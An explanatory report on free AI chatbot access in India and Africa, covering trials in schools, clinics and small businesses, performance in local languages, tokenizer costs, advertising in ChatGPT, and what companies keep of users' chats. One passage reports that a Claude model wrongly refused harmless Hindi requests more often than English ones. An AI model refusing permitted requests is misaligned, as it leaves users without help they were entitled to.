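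Penda's experience suggests that free software alone is not enough. In an earlier version of its tool, officers had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically, and the benefits grew once managers encouraged staff to use it. A clinician with free ChatGPT on her phone has to remember to ask, type in the details and check the answer against Kenyan guidelines herself.

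It is still unclear whether such tools weaken clinical skill. During the first study, the share of AI-group visits that initially triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. The officers may have learned to avoid mistakes, or learned what to write in the notes to avoid a warning. Neither study tested the officers after taking the tool away, as the Turkish researchers did with their students. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the tool for a long time could erode officers' skills.

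### Business advice in Kenya

The trial of business advice came closer to simply giving people an assistant, because they used it without a teacher or supervisor, though it was built for business advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs over five months. They gave a randomly chosen group access to a GPT-4 business assistant on WhatsApp and compared that group's revenues and profits with those of the others.

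The researchers found no clear average effect. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that entrepreneurs who were already doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The gap between the two groups was over 0.20 standard deviations.

Struggling owners seem to have differed from the others in which suggestions they acted on, not in the quality of their questions or the advice they got. Suppose an assistant gives a shopkeeper five ideas, including a price cut and a new product that customers have been asking for. An experienced owner may know that the price cut would wipe out her margin, while a less experienced one may try it because it is easy. Good advice is less useful to owners who can't tell which parts fit their situation, and a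 better model would not necessarily fix that.

This result is the most worrying for defenders of free access, because they expect the greatest benefit where people have the least expert help. But it comes from one trial with an older model, and splitting the sample into strong and weak performers makes each estimate less certain.

### What a free subscription leaves out

| Trial | What came with the assistant | Main result | Who gained most |
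|---|---|---|---|
| English, Nigeria | Teachers, prepared prompts, computer labs | +0.24 standard deviations (0.10 to 0.37) | Stronger and better-off pupils |
| Mathematics, Sierra Leone | Trained teachers, planned lessons, shared devices | +0.26 (0.03 to 0.49) | Stronger pupils |
| Mathematics, Ghana | Structured lessons, phones, weekly sessions at school | +0.36, but the study understates the uncertainty | Not broken down by ability |
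| Mathematics, Turkey | School practice sessions | 17% lower test score with the plain chatbot | Tutor users avoided most of the loss |
| Clinics, Kenya | Trained clinicians, local guidelines, automatic warnings | Odds of treatment failure 23% lower (45% lower to 8% higher) | No clear difference between patient groups |
| Small businesses, Kenya | An assistant built for business advice | No clear average effect | Owners already doing well |
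| Undergraduates, United States | One supervised study session | +0.21 after a week, narrowly short of significance | Probably those who asked for explanations |

None of these trials randomly gave people in a poorer country an ordinary consumer subscription and tracked how they used it. The Middlebury experiment tested the most similar product, but it lasted one session at an American college. The Kenyan business trial had the most similar setting but used a specialised assistant. The effect of the Indian giveaways on learning, health or income is therefore unknown, even after a year of free ChatGPT Go.

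The programme trials probably overstate the benefits of free chatbot access alone. Copilot was free in Benin City, but the six-week programme cost about $48 per pupil, excluding electricity and buildings, because it needed teachers, training, materials and internet connections. A company that gives away a subscription pays for none of these. Google itself says teachers were essential to the result in Sierra Leone.

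Usage is another difference. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes completed the 12 hours Google had requested, because their teachers put the sessions on the timetable. Google notes that take-up of new tools often stays around 5% when people can choose. The average effect on everyone offered a tool is roughly the share who use it properly multiplied by the effect on those users. If 5% of students with a free subscription used it as a tutor and each gained 0.25 standard deviations, the average gain would be 0.0125. A trial needs about 250 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.25, but about 100,000 in each to detect one of 0.0125. If many other students used the chatbot to copy homework, the average effect could easily be negative.

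The trial of the Nigerian programme also compared its students with others who got no extra help. An Indian student can already use a free chatbot, so the giveaway adds only the paid plan's extra features. The programme trials are more relevant to a school in Sierra Leone where pupils have no chatbot, provided that someone also supplies the devices and the lessons.

People who were already ahead often gained the most. In Sierra Leone, the estimates imply that a pupil one standard deviation above average in mathematics gained about 0.45, while a pupil equally far below average gained about 0.06. In Nigeria, the corresponding gains on the whole test were about 0.46 and 0.16, and pupils from better-off homes also gained more. Girls there gained more than boys, but De Simone and colleagues warn that a single girls' school may explain this. Pupils who read poorly or have rarely used a computer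 will find it harder to learn from a text chatbot, and a subscription alone won't solve either problem.

An AI company could find out how its free chatbot affects students for much less than it spends on providing it. It could randomly offer some students the plain assistant and others a version that starts in a tutoring mode, then pay an independent body to test both groups without AI at the end of term. Both groups would keep their free access. If the tutoring group scored higher, the company could make that version the default for school questions at almost no cost, and students who only wanted the answer could still switch it off.

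## How well assistants work in local languages

Most of the African trials tested assistants in English. Schools in Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Ghana teach mainly in English after the first few years, and Kenyan clinicians write their notes in English. It is therefore unclear how much an assistant would help a farmer who reads only Amharic, or a mother in eastern India who asks in Odia about her baby's fever.

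The best models now understand many of the world's larger languages almost as well as English. They write less well in smaller languages, and speech recognition is often poor. Cheap models lose more quality outside English than the best ones do, and free users often get the cheap models.

### Why some languages get worse answers

A model learns a language mainly from text, and most languages have little text online. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) lists GPT-4o's average scores on three tests from AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages. The tests cover exam questions, maths problems and whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4o scored 74.4% in Swahili and 37.0% in Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal. Both languages use Latin letters, but Swahili has far more text online. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models should do better, but the gap in available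 text remains.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor predictor of how well assistants work in it. On the harder translation items in *M-GATE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 in Maltese and 0.67 in Kinyarwanda, which has more than twenty times as many speakers. The European Union pays people to translate its laws into Maltese, one of its official languages, and developers can train on the results, but Rwanda has no similar institution funding translation into Kinyarwanda.

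Many web pages in small languages are machine translations of English ones, and a model trained on them learns the translation software's mistakes. Developers also machine-translate English training examples to fill gaps, which causes the same problem. Translated text also keeps the assumptions of the English original, so a Hausa answer about feeding a baby might be grammatical but recommend foods that nobody sells in Kano.

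Human feedback is scarcer too. A company can hire thousands of people to compare answers in English, but it will struggle to find many Tigrinya speakers who can also tell good medical advice from bad. It therefore relies on what the model learns from English feedback carrying over to other languages, which may happen only partly. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examines the pattern of internal activity that marks a model's trained assistant character in about thirty languages. The pattern was weaker, and less like the English one, in languages with less web text. The study didn't test whether answers in those languages were worse, but its findings give some reason to expect that they are.

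### How tokenizers raise the cost

Before a model reads a message, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. To build a tokenizer, a developer usually starts with single bytes, the units computers use to store text, and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs most often in a large sample. OpenAI stopped joining pairs at about 200,000 tokens. Because English dominates such samples, most common English words become a single token. Santali, an Indian language with its own script, is so rare online that the bytes in its letters hardly ever get joined. Each letter takes three bytes, so a six-letter word can need 18 tokens.

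If a message takes 20 tokens in English and 100 in another language, an allowance of 10,000 tokens covers 500 messages in English but only 100 in the other.

In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026), Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam measured the real ratios for Indian languages by running 2,009 translated sentences through public tokenizers. Somide did similar work for African languages. Both studies tested o200k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 still used it, according to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026). The table applies the ratios from these studies to the same 20-token message.

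| Language | Ratio to English | Tokens per message | Messages from 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 20 | 500 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 27 | 370 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 31 | 325 |
| Hindi | 1.57 | 31 | 318 |
| Tamil | 1.98 | 40 | 253 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 100 | 100 |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 147 | 68 |
| Santali | 13.72 | 274 | 36 |

The made-up example is almost exactly right for Odia, which has more than 35 million speakers. The Amharic figure is probably too high because Somide compared tokens per word. One Amharic word often carries the meaning of two or three English words, so an Amharic translation has fewer words.

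Free users of ChatGPT don't buy tokens, and their ordinary text chats are now unlimited, but needing more tokens still puts Odia speakers at a disadvantage. A model writes one token at a time, so they wait longer for an answer of the same length. It can also process only a limited number of tokens at once, so it loses track of the beginning of a long conversation sooner. Serving these users costs the company more, which gives it a reason to set tighter limits or use a cheaper model.

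Charities and small firms that build on a company's model pay the extra cost of local languages themselves. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost ₹56,640 in English, ₹89,145 in Hindi and ₹283,601 in Odia. On Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, the Odia version would cost about ₹5,100, because Sarvam charges much less per token and its tokenizer uses only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English. The choice of model can therefore affect the cost much more than the language does, though the estimate doesn't account for the quality of the answers.

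Light use is affordable even at the worst of these ratios. A year of answers for the average teacher in the Sierra Leone study cost about three cents in English and would cost about 22 cents at the Amharic ratio.

Developers can fix most of this when they build a new tokenizer. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI cut Malayalam's token count relative to English from 8.94 times to 1.95 times, but Santali's rose slightly. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 needs only 2.47 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, and Sarvam's tokenizer needs 1.81 times as many for Santali. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found that Bengali took 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, but about 4.5 times as many on two other open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. A clinic that runs such a model on its own laptop avoids a company's fees, but the extra tokens slow the answers.

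A better tokenizer won't necessarily give better answers, though. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation between the token ratio and GPT-4o's test scores (r = 0.04). GPT-4o did badly in Wolof even though Wolof text takes few tokens, so Wolof speakers mostly need models trained on more Wolof text. Amharic takes far more tokens, yet GPT-4o scored 59.3% in it. Amharic speakers would benefit from a tokenizer that splits their text into fewer tokens.

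### Scores on translated questions

The most widely used multilingual test is Global-MMLU, a set of English multiple-choice exam questions, on subjects from law to physics, translated into 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score in a language as a percentage of its score in English. An October 2025 copy gives older models' scores on an earlier set of translated questions, so comparisons between older and newer models are approximate.

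| Language | Largest model, 2025 (Opus 4) | Largest model, 2026 (Fable 5.2) | Small model, 2025 (Haiku 3.5) | Small model, 2026 (Haiku 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.4% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 99.2% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 98.5% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

On this test, the gap has nearly disappeared for the best model and narrowed sharply for the small one. Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*, an independent comparison on a shorter version of the test, also shows small gaps. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 95 in English and 94 in Hindi.

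However, a ratio of 87% can mean more than twice as many mistakes. If the small model answered 90% of questions correctly in English, it would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba, making 22 mistakes per hundred questions instead of 10.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% across 42 languages, including Igbo and Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, but a poor score in Chichewa would barely lower that average. *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the two organisations began a project in June 2026 to bring Chichewa into AI models, so they evidently think the models' Chichewa needs more work.

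A test question about American law is still about American law after it is translated into Yoruba. The multiple-choice format is an even bigger limitation, because a model can understand the question, reason in English and answer "B" without writing any Yoruba. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a model writes in Yoruba, which matters to a shopkeeper who wants help with a letter to her landlord.

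The gaps between languages also depend on how hard the questions are. In *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses puzzles with step-by-step solutions, the Gemini models tested were nearly perfect in every language on easy tasks. Gaps appeared at medium difficulty and were largest in Tamil and Telugu. An assistant that answers simple questions well in Telugu may therefore still answer a student's harder questions poorly.

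### Questions written locally, and answers written out

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test that avoids translation. OpenAI asked 261 Indian experts to write questions on subjects such as food, religion, law and literature. The test has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The model being tested writes a full answer, and another model gives the answer points for meeting the expert's criteria.

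GPT-5 earned 34.9% of the points, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 34.3%, according to Adda247, an Indian exam-preparation site. GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, earned 12.1%. These scores are much lower than those on Global-MMLU, but OpenAI kept only questions that most of its best models had failed, so GPT-5 would do much better on ordinary questions about India. The questions also differ by language, so the test doesn't measure how far performance in Hindi lags behind English.

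Later models do well on MILU, an easier test of local knowledge that covers ten Indian languages and English, with questions that depend on Indian culture. Anthropic reports an average of 93.0% for Fable 5.1, so ignorance of India is no longer a general failing of the best models.

Results are worse for smaller models and for languages with less text. *ADAGE* (2026) tests whether 14 models understand proverbs collected from native sources. The best score was 93.0% in Japanese, 70.1% in Arabic and 41.3% in Amharic, where guessing would get 25%. The models scored 32 to 52 percentage points lower in Amharic than on a similar English test. The models tested came from open-weight families such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and the best commercial models might do considerably better.

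Models are better at understanding local languages than at writing them. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation, particularly into African languages, was clearly harder than the report's other tasks. Even the much newer GPT-5.5 did poorly on the hard Kinyarwanda translations in *M-GATE*.

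*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) uses a tougher test, in which a model translates a text through a chain of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 on chains of widely used languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones. The next-best model fell to 43.7 on the African and South American chains. Errors add up along a chain, so a single translation would usually be better than these scores suggest, but a model that scores that low probably isn't ready to write health leaflets.

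One workaround is to translate a question into English, have the assistant answer in English, and translate the answer back. In the *INDIC QA BENCHMARK*, which covers 11 Indian languages, this worked better than asking multilingual models directly. It is a good option where translation software is strong, but in a language like Wolof there is little text to train either the translation software or the assistant, and both translations can introduce mistakes.

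### Speech, mixed languages and advice

People who can't read need to speak to an assistant, and the quality gap does the most damage in speech. The word error rates quoted earlier for languages such as Swahili and Tamil understate the effect on a whole question. At a 30% error rate, the low end for those languages, a ten-word question would be transcribed correctly only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰) if errors were independent. At 5%, the high end for English, it would be transcribed correctly about 60% of the time. The real difference is smaller because errors tend to cluster and many are harmless.

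Accents cause trouble for voice systems even in well-supported languages. Whitehead (2026), in *South African Voice AI Stumbles on Local Accents, Latency and Languages*, reports that voice systems in South Africa struggle with local accents and languages and are slow to reply. Delays are a bigger problem on a phone call than in a text chat because people may think the line has gone dead.

Assistants may work about as well in mixed-language text as in a single local language. Many Indians type in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, and GPT-5 scored about the same on IndQA in Hinglish (44%) as in Hindi (45%), though the questions differed. Hinglish also needs fewer tokens than Hindi in its own script on OpenAI's tokenizer (1.28 times as many as English), because it reuses English words and letters. These results may not extend to every mixture or every assistant, since Anthropic advises customers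 to use a language's native script for the best results, which someone who types Marathi in English letters is unlikely to do.

There is very little evidence on how well assistants give medical or farming advice in small languages. None of the tests above checks whether an assistant gives a farmer the right pesticide dose in Kinyarwanda, or tells a parent who describes a child's convulsions in Odia to take the child to hospital. General scores are a weak substitute, because a translation can be 95% correct and still have "every two days" where it should have "twice a day". An organisation that wants to offer such advice through an assistant should have local nurses or farm advisers check its real answers before launch.

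Assistants may also behave less safely in other languages, because companies do much of their safety training in English. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven languages, including Hindi and Arabic, and found that it responded safely to at least 99% of harmful requests in each. It wrongly refused 0.94% of harmless requests in Hindi, compared with 0.21% in English. All seven are major languages with plenty of text to train on. In languages with much less, a model may be more likely to miss a dangerous request or fail to recognise that a user is in danger.

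### Which model a free user gets

Companies usually publish scores for their best models at full effort. Anthropic's 2026 table, for example, uses the maximum effort setting, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. With that reasoning turned off, Sonnet 4.6 scored about seven points lower on Global-MMLU. Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* describes a smaller difference at OpenAI, where the everyday version of GPT-5 did slightly worse than the earlier o3 model in all 13 languages tested, while the version that reasons first roughly matched o3.

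Using a smaller model can widen the gap in accuracy between English and other languages more than reducing a model's reasoning does. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) measures this gap on school maths problems. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in other languages fell from 99.3% to 86.5%, but its gap from English stayed at 0.4 points. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the gap was 24.7 points with one billion parameters, 13.4 with four billion and 4.1 with 27 billion.

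When a company moves free users to a smaller model, speakers of some languages lose more quality than others. Going from Claude Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5 lowers the score relative to English by less than two points in Spanish and by 11.5 points in Yoruba. Claude isn't part of the Indian or African giveaways, but other companies' small models have had the same weakness. In 2024 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o mini got 93.9% on a science test in English and 42.7% in Amharic.

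When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, free users who reached their limit got a mini version until the limit reset. Even without a limit on text chats, the service can use a cheaper model for some answers. A user in Ibadan who hears that ChatGPT is good at Yoruba cannot easily tell whether the claim applies to the model answering her.

Some cheaper models are good enough to make this less of a problem. *DeepSEA* (2026) tests South-East Asian languages, and its two best translators were GPT-5.6 Luna, which powers Go's reasoning mode, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line. Gemini's maths score fell only from 99.2 in English to 96.4 in low-resource languages. Two open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, small enough for a laptop, translated very badly into those languages. Both date from 2024, so a charity choosing a small model today should test newer ones before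 ruling them out.

### Will the gap close without special effort?

Optimists expect larger models and data from millions of new users to fix assistants' weaknesses in local languages. The record so far supports them more than the pessimists. In OpenAI's 2024 results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% on the science test in English and 6.1% in Amharic, which made it too inaccurate to be useful to an Amharic-speaking pupil. In Yoruba, Haiku 5.5, a small model from 2026, comes closer to its English score than Anthropic's largest model did in 2025. If this continues, free users will get today's best quality in a year or two.

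But the evidence for this trend comes from languages that have tests. The world has about 7,000 languages, and Global-MMLU covers 42. India's Bhili is not one of them. Tests are easiest to build for languages with translators and existing text, which also help a model learn. Progress in Yoruba therefore makes progress in Bhili more plausible, but Bhili may not improve as fast.

High scores also make the remaining weaknesses harder to detect. OpenAI calls an older translated test "saturated" because the top models all score near the maximum. Tests of free writing, local proverbs and long translations still show large gaps, but few of them cover the newest models, so some of those gaps may have closed.

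Usage data seems most likely to improve assistants in Hindi and Hinglish, because so many Indians already chat in them. When an assistant works poorly in a language, people who also know English switch to English, and people who don't may stop asking. The company then collects few conversations in the languages where it most needs them, and roughly half the text in those is the model's own clumsy writing. This makes the assistant harder to improve in those languages.

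Companies can break the loop by paying for what the web lacks. They could hire speakers to write and grade answers, record voices from different regions, and reserve part of the tokenizer's vocabulary for neglected scripts. Gemma 4's tokenizer uses a third as many tokens for Amharic as OpenAI's does, and Google didn't need millions of Ethiopian users before building it.

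## Later payments, advertising and data collected from free users

Airtel's offer of a free year of Perplexity Pro is the oldest of the big Indian giveaways, and the first users' free year ended in July 2026. Perplexity had about 2.6 million monthly users in India before the offer, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported by TechCrunch. The number peaked at 22 million in October 2025 and had fallen to nearly 14 million by July 2026. Perplexity's Indian revenue rose by about 60% after the offer closed to new customers.

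The offer almost certainly attracted users, since Perplexity grew much faster in India than elsewhere that year. But these figures don't yet show lock-in, where users stay because leaving has become difficult.

Each free year began on activation, so someone who signed up at the October peak could use Perplexity Pro without paying until October 2026. By the end of July 2026, the free year had ended only for people who claimed the offer in its first two weeks. The July count therefore consists mostly of people who were still using Perplexity Pro for free.

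Perplexity lost about 8 million monthly users in the nine months after its peak, over a third of the total, even though nearly everyone who had taken the offer could have kept using it for free. The users who left were not locked in, and many had probably tried it once because it appeared in Airtel's app.

The revenue figure is hard to interpret without knowing how small Perplexity's Indian revenue was to begin with. Some of the growth may come from people who forgot to cancel, and some from customers who never had the offer. Closing the offer alone could have raised revenue, since anyone who wanted Perplexity Pro after that had to buy it. Sensor Tower's revenue estimates generally cover app store payments, so they miss subscriptions bought on a website.

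A better test would follow people who used Perplexity regularly during the free year and count how many were paying for it three months after the year ended. It would also need a comparison group, such as similar customers of another carrier, because some users would have subscribed without the free year.

Perplexity and Airtel could both benefit from their deal in India even if every free user cancelled. In comments carried by Scroll.in, Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital policy publication MediaNama, said that the deal should improve "stickiness and usage" but, more importantly, help Perplexity raise money. He noted that Perplexity's valuation rose after the Indian offer began. Inc42's *Airtel Rethinks Its Power Play With Perplexity Deal* describes the subscription as a way for Airtel to keep customers while spending little cash.

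Most of those users would find the full price steep. Airtel valued the subscription at ₹17,000 a year, about 7% of India's GDP per person. Perplexity had also given up on advertising by February 2026 and turned to professionals who pay for long, complicated tasks, according to Sacra's investor research piece *Perplexity Targets Prosumer Work Against Claude*. Casual users who will not subscribe now bring the company very little.

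### ChatGPT Go's first renewals

ChatGPT Go is a better test of whether free users become paying ones, because many more Indians can afford it and OpenAI collected users' payment details at the start of the free year. The Week's *ChatGPT Go 1-year free trial for Indian users comes with THIS catch* (2025) pointed out on the offer's first day that OpenAI could then start charging them automatically in the thirteenth month.

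Since the first renewals fell due in November 2026, the Indian press has published guides to stopping the charge, such as Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026). Under the Indian central bank's rules for recurring payments, a bank must alert the customer at least 24 hours before taking the money, and the customer can cancel the standing permission. But a payment of up to ₹15,000 needs no new approval, so a customer who ignores the alert is charged.

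OpenAI's terms may also encourage people to leave cancelling until the last minute. *ChatGPT Go promotions and referrals*, which covers promotions in general, says that free access may end as soon as the user cancels, and that subscribing again won't restore the offer. If that applied to the free year in India, a careful user who cancelled at the end of the second month would have lost the remaining ten months. Waiting until the eleventh month makes more sense, but people can forget to cancel.

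Kanchwala reports that some Go subscribers in India who try to cancel are offered three months at ₹99 a month, or ₹297 in total instead of ₹1,197. They reportedly get the offer by giving price as their reason for leaving and naming Gemini as the replacement. OpenAI has not explained who qualifies or whether the discount is a test, a regional promotion or a standing policy.

The discount is some evidence against strong lock-in, because OpenAI would not need to cut its price by 75% for departing users if they found it hard to leave. It also suggests that OpenAI sees Gemini as a real alternative for these users, which is reasonable given that Jio was giving Gemini's paid version to many of the same people. But three more months also give users more time to build up habits and stored chats, and they may forget to cancel before the new renewal date.

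OpenAI has published no figures on how many of the first free users cancelled, stayed at full price or took the discount. Early renewal numbers would be misleading because they would include people who had not yet noticed the charge. Someone who accepted three months at ₹99 in November 2026 will not be charged the full price until February 2027, so subscription numbers could not show much about what Indians will pay for before spring 2027.

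The price is still a serious obstacle. At ₹399 a month, Go costs more than twice what the average Indian spends on mobile data. Many users can also do without Go now that the free plan has improved. Most people seem likely to return to the free plan, while a small share pay. OpenAI has already found another way to earn money from those who don't.

### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 and brought them to India on 27 August. Gupta (2026) reports in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that more than 50 brands were due to start advertising that week. The advertisements are labelled and appear below ChatGPT's answers for logged-in adults on the Free or Go plan.

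Indians who were promised a free year of Go, a paid plan, therefore started seeing advertisements before the year was up. Those who now pay ₹399 a month will keep seeing them. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the Free plan can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers don't have this option, so to avoid advertisements they must go back to the Free plan or move up to Plus, which cost ₹1,999 a month in India when Go launched.

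OpenAI picks each advertisement mainly by what the user is talking about. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a person looking up recipes who sees an advertisement for a meal kit. The selection also depends on the user's general location and language, as well as the advertiser's targeting choices and bid. If the user has left personalization on, OpenAI can also use past chats, stored memories and earlier reactions to advertisements. Turning personalization off limits it to the current conversation.

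Advertisers don't get the conversations. OpenAI says it gives them totals, such as views and clicks, and never sells users' data to them. Information also flows from advertisers to OpenAI. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) mentions "custom audiences" and a "Pixel". In online advertising, a pixel is normally code on the advertiser's website that reports what visitors do there, and a custom audience is usually a list of people the advertiser wants to reach. OpenAI may therefore learn from an advertiser that a particular user bought a phone, even if it tells the advertiser nothing about her.

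Advertising brings in little money per user so far. OpenAI announced on 31 August that its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, and it had more than 1 billion weekly users. That is about a dollar per user per year, although many of those users see no advertisements. India had over 100 million weekly users in February 2026, so at the same average, advertising there would bring in about $100 million a year. OpenAI would earn as much from fewer than 2 million Go subscribers, who each pay about $54 a year. The $100 million estimate for India is probably too high, because advertisers generally pay less there than in wealthier markets, as exchange4media's *India gave ChatGPT users. Can it now give OpenAI ad revenue?* (2026) notes.

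At the 2024 prices that Björkegren and colleagues used, though, a dollar would pay for about 3,300 short chatbot answers. Ten cents would cover three years of questions from the average teacher in their Sierra Leone study. These estimates exclude the cost of training models and assume a cheap one, but they suggest that advertising could pay for a basic assistant for people who will never be able to afford a subscription. This is the best argument for advertising, and OpenAI defends its own advertisements in much the same way, saying that they "support broader access".

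The argument depends on companies wanting to reach those people. In August, OpenAI expanded self-service advertising to India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, but its announcement did not mention the rest of Africa. In India, a business can start with a daily budget of ₹725, or about $8, which a coaching centre or a furniture shop could afford. A village in Malawi has fewer such businesses, and its residents have less money to spend at them, so an AI company that relied on advertising would have little reason to give those residents a good model.

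Advertising also gives OpenAI an interest in what users buy, and people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box. OpenAI keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and doesn't show them to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. Debt is not on its published list of excluded topics. Financial companies may advertise if they meet stricter conditions, so a father who asks how to pay overdue school fees might see a loan offer below sensible advice. OpenAI's system must also detect a sensitive conversation to keep advertisements out of it, which may be harder in Odia or Hinglish than in English.

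OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems and do not influence answers. There is no evidence that they do. A consumer group could test the claim by putting the same thousand shopping questions to accounts with and without advertisements, in English and Hindi, and counting how often the answers recommended brands that were advertising at the time. It would have to repeat the test, because OpenAI plans new formats and "more native" ways for businesses to deal with users inside ChatGPT.

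Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. This includes chats with the assistant in WhatsApp if the user has linked WhatsApp to their other Meta accounts. Meta excludes subjects such as religion, health and political views, but users cannot opt out. At launch, Meta left out the European Union, Britain and South Korea, where privacy law is stricter, but made no such exception for India or Malawi. OpenAI has also withheld personalized advertisements from most of Europe.

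### What the companies keep

Individuals who pay for ChatGPT have the same default on training data as free users. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on an individual's chats, including those of Go subscribers, unless that person opts out. It does not train on business customers' chats, or on questions that reach its models through other companies' software, unless the customer agrees.

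A teacher's question about fractions may be used to train OpenAI's models if it is typed into ChatGPT, but not if it is sent through a charity's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model, unless the charity has opted in. A ministry that paid for the answers its teachers receive could get this protection without buying subscriptions. It would still have to decide what data the charity itself may keep.

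The table sets out the rules for personal accounts. Those for Google, Meta and Perplexity are as they stood in late 2025.

| Company | Uses chats for training by default | How long it keeps them | Human review | How to opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Yes, of some chats | A setting, which covers new chats only |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes, for adults | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to three years for chats that reviewers have seen | Yes, of a sample | Turn off the activity setting; Google still keeps chats for up to 72 hours |
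| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | No fixed period | Yes, in some cases | No general opt-out in India or most of Africa |
| Perplexity | Yes | While the account exists, then up to 30 days | Not clearly described | A setting |

OpenAI says it reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, and Google separates chats from the user's account before reviewers read them. Neither precaution helps much if the message itself identifies the user, as when a woman writes that she is the only midwife in a named village.

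Opting out takes a few taps, but users have to know the choice exists. Someone who got Gemini with a phone plan may never open the privacy settings, and the explanation may not be in a language she reads. The ChatGPT setting applies only to conversations after the user changes it, so someone who finds it eleven months into a free year has already let OpenAI use her conversations from those months.

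Courts can also override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 an American judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted. Until the order ended in late September, OpenAI had to keep a copy of a chat even if a user in India deleted it.

Sharing a phone creates a more immediate risk, because anyone who picks it up can read the chat history. Many of the Sierra Leonean teachers lent their phones to colleagues, and in many Indian homes several people use one handset. A teenager who asks about contraception may worry much more about her brother reading the chat than about a reviewer in California. The most useful privacy feature for her, if she knows about it, is probably ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which leaves no history, shows no advertisements and isn't used for training.

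Carriers learn less about users than the AI companies do. Customers claim a bundled subscription through the carrier's app, so Airtel and Jio can tell who activated it. Like any network, they can also see when a phone connects to Gemini or Perplexity and how much data it uses. They ordinarily cannot read the messages, which are encrypted. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have not published their contracts with carriers, so it is unclear what other information the companies share, such as whether a customer is still using the service. There is no evidence that the carriers receive the chats.

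Ordinary SMS has no end-to-end encryption, so a carrier that runs an SMS chatbot, as Africell does, can read every question and answer and see the phone number. In countries where buyers must register a SIM card with an identity document, the number can be traced to a name. People with the cheapest phones would thus have the least privacy. An SMS service for health or legal questions ought to delete its messages quickly.

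### Did Indian chats improve the models?

Critics sometimes say that companies gave away subscriptions to obtain training data, and that the data made their models much better. The first claim is plausible, since OpenAI says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it". But OpenAI has not said how much these conversations improve ChatGPT, what share of the improvement comes from India, or whether the free year of Go added anything to the data it already collected from people on the Free plan.

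If each of ChatGPT's 73 million daily users in India sent five 20-word messages, they would write about 7 billion words a day, or 2.7 trillion a year. By comparison, Meta trained Llama 3, an open-weight model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. Unlike web pages, chats also show the company where its model failed, because users rephrase their questions or complain that an answer made no sense.

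Most of this text is less valuable than one would expect from the total. If a million students ask about photosynthesis before the same exam, their questions add little to the first thousand. Companies also have to filter out personal details, nonsense and chats in which the user was wrong. Someone who uses the paid plan to make more images does not necessarily write more in Marathi.

Anthropic's small models also closed most of the gap between their Hindi and English scores from 2025 to 2026, though the company ran no national giveaway in India. A company can therefore make much progress in an Indian language without one. This doesn't prove that data from Indian users is useless, because Anthropic has Indian customers and trains on some of their chats.

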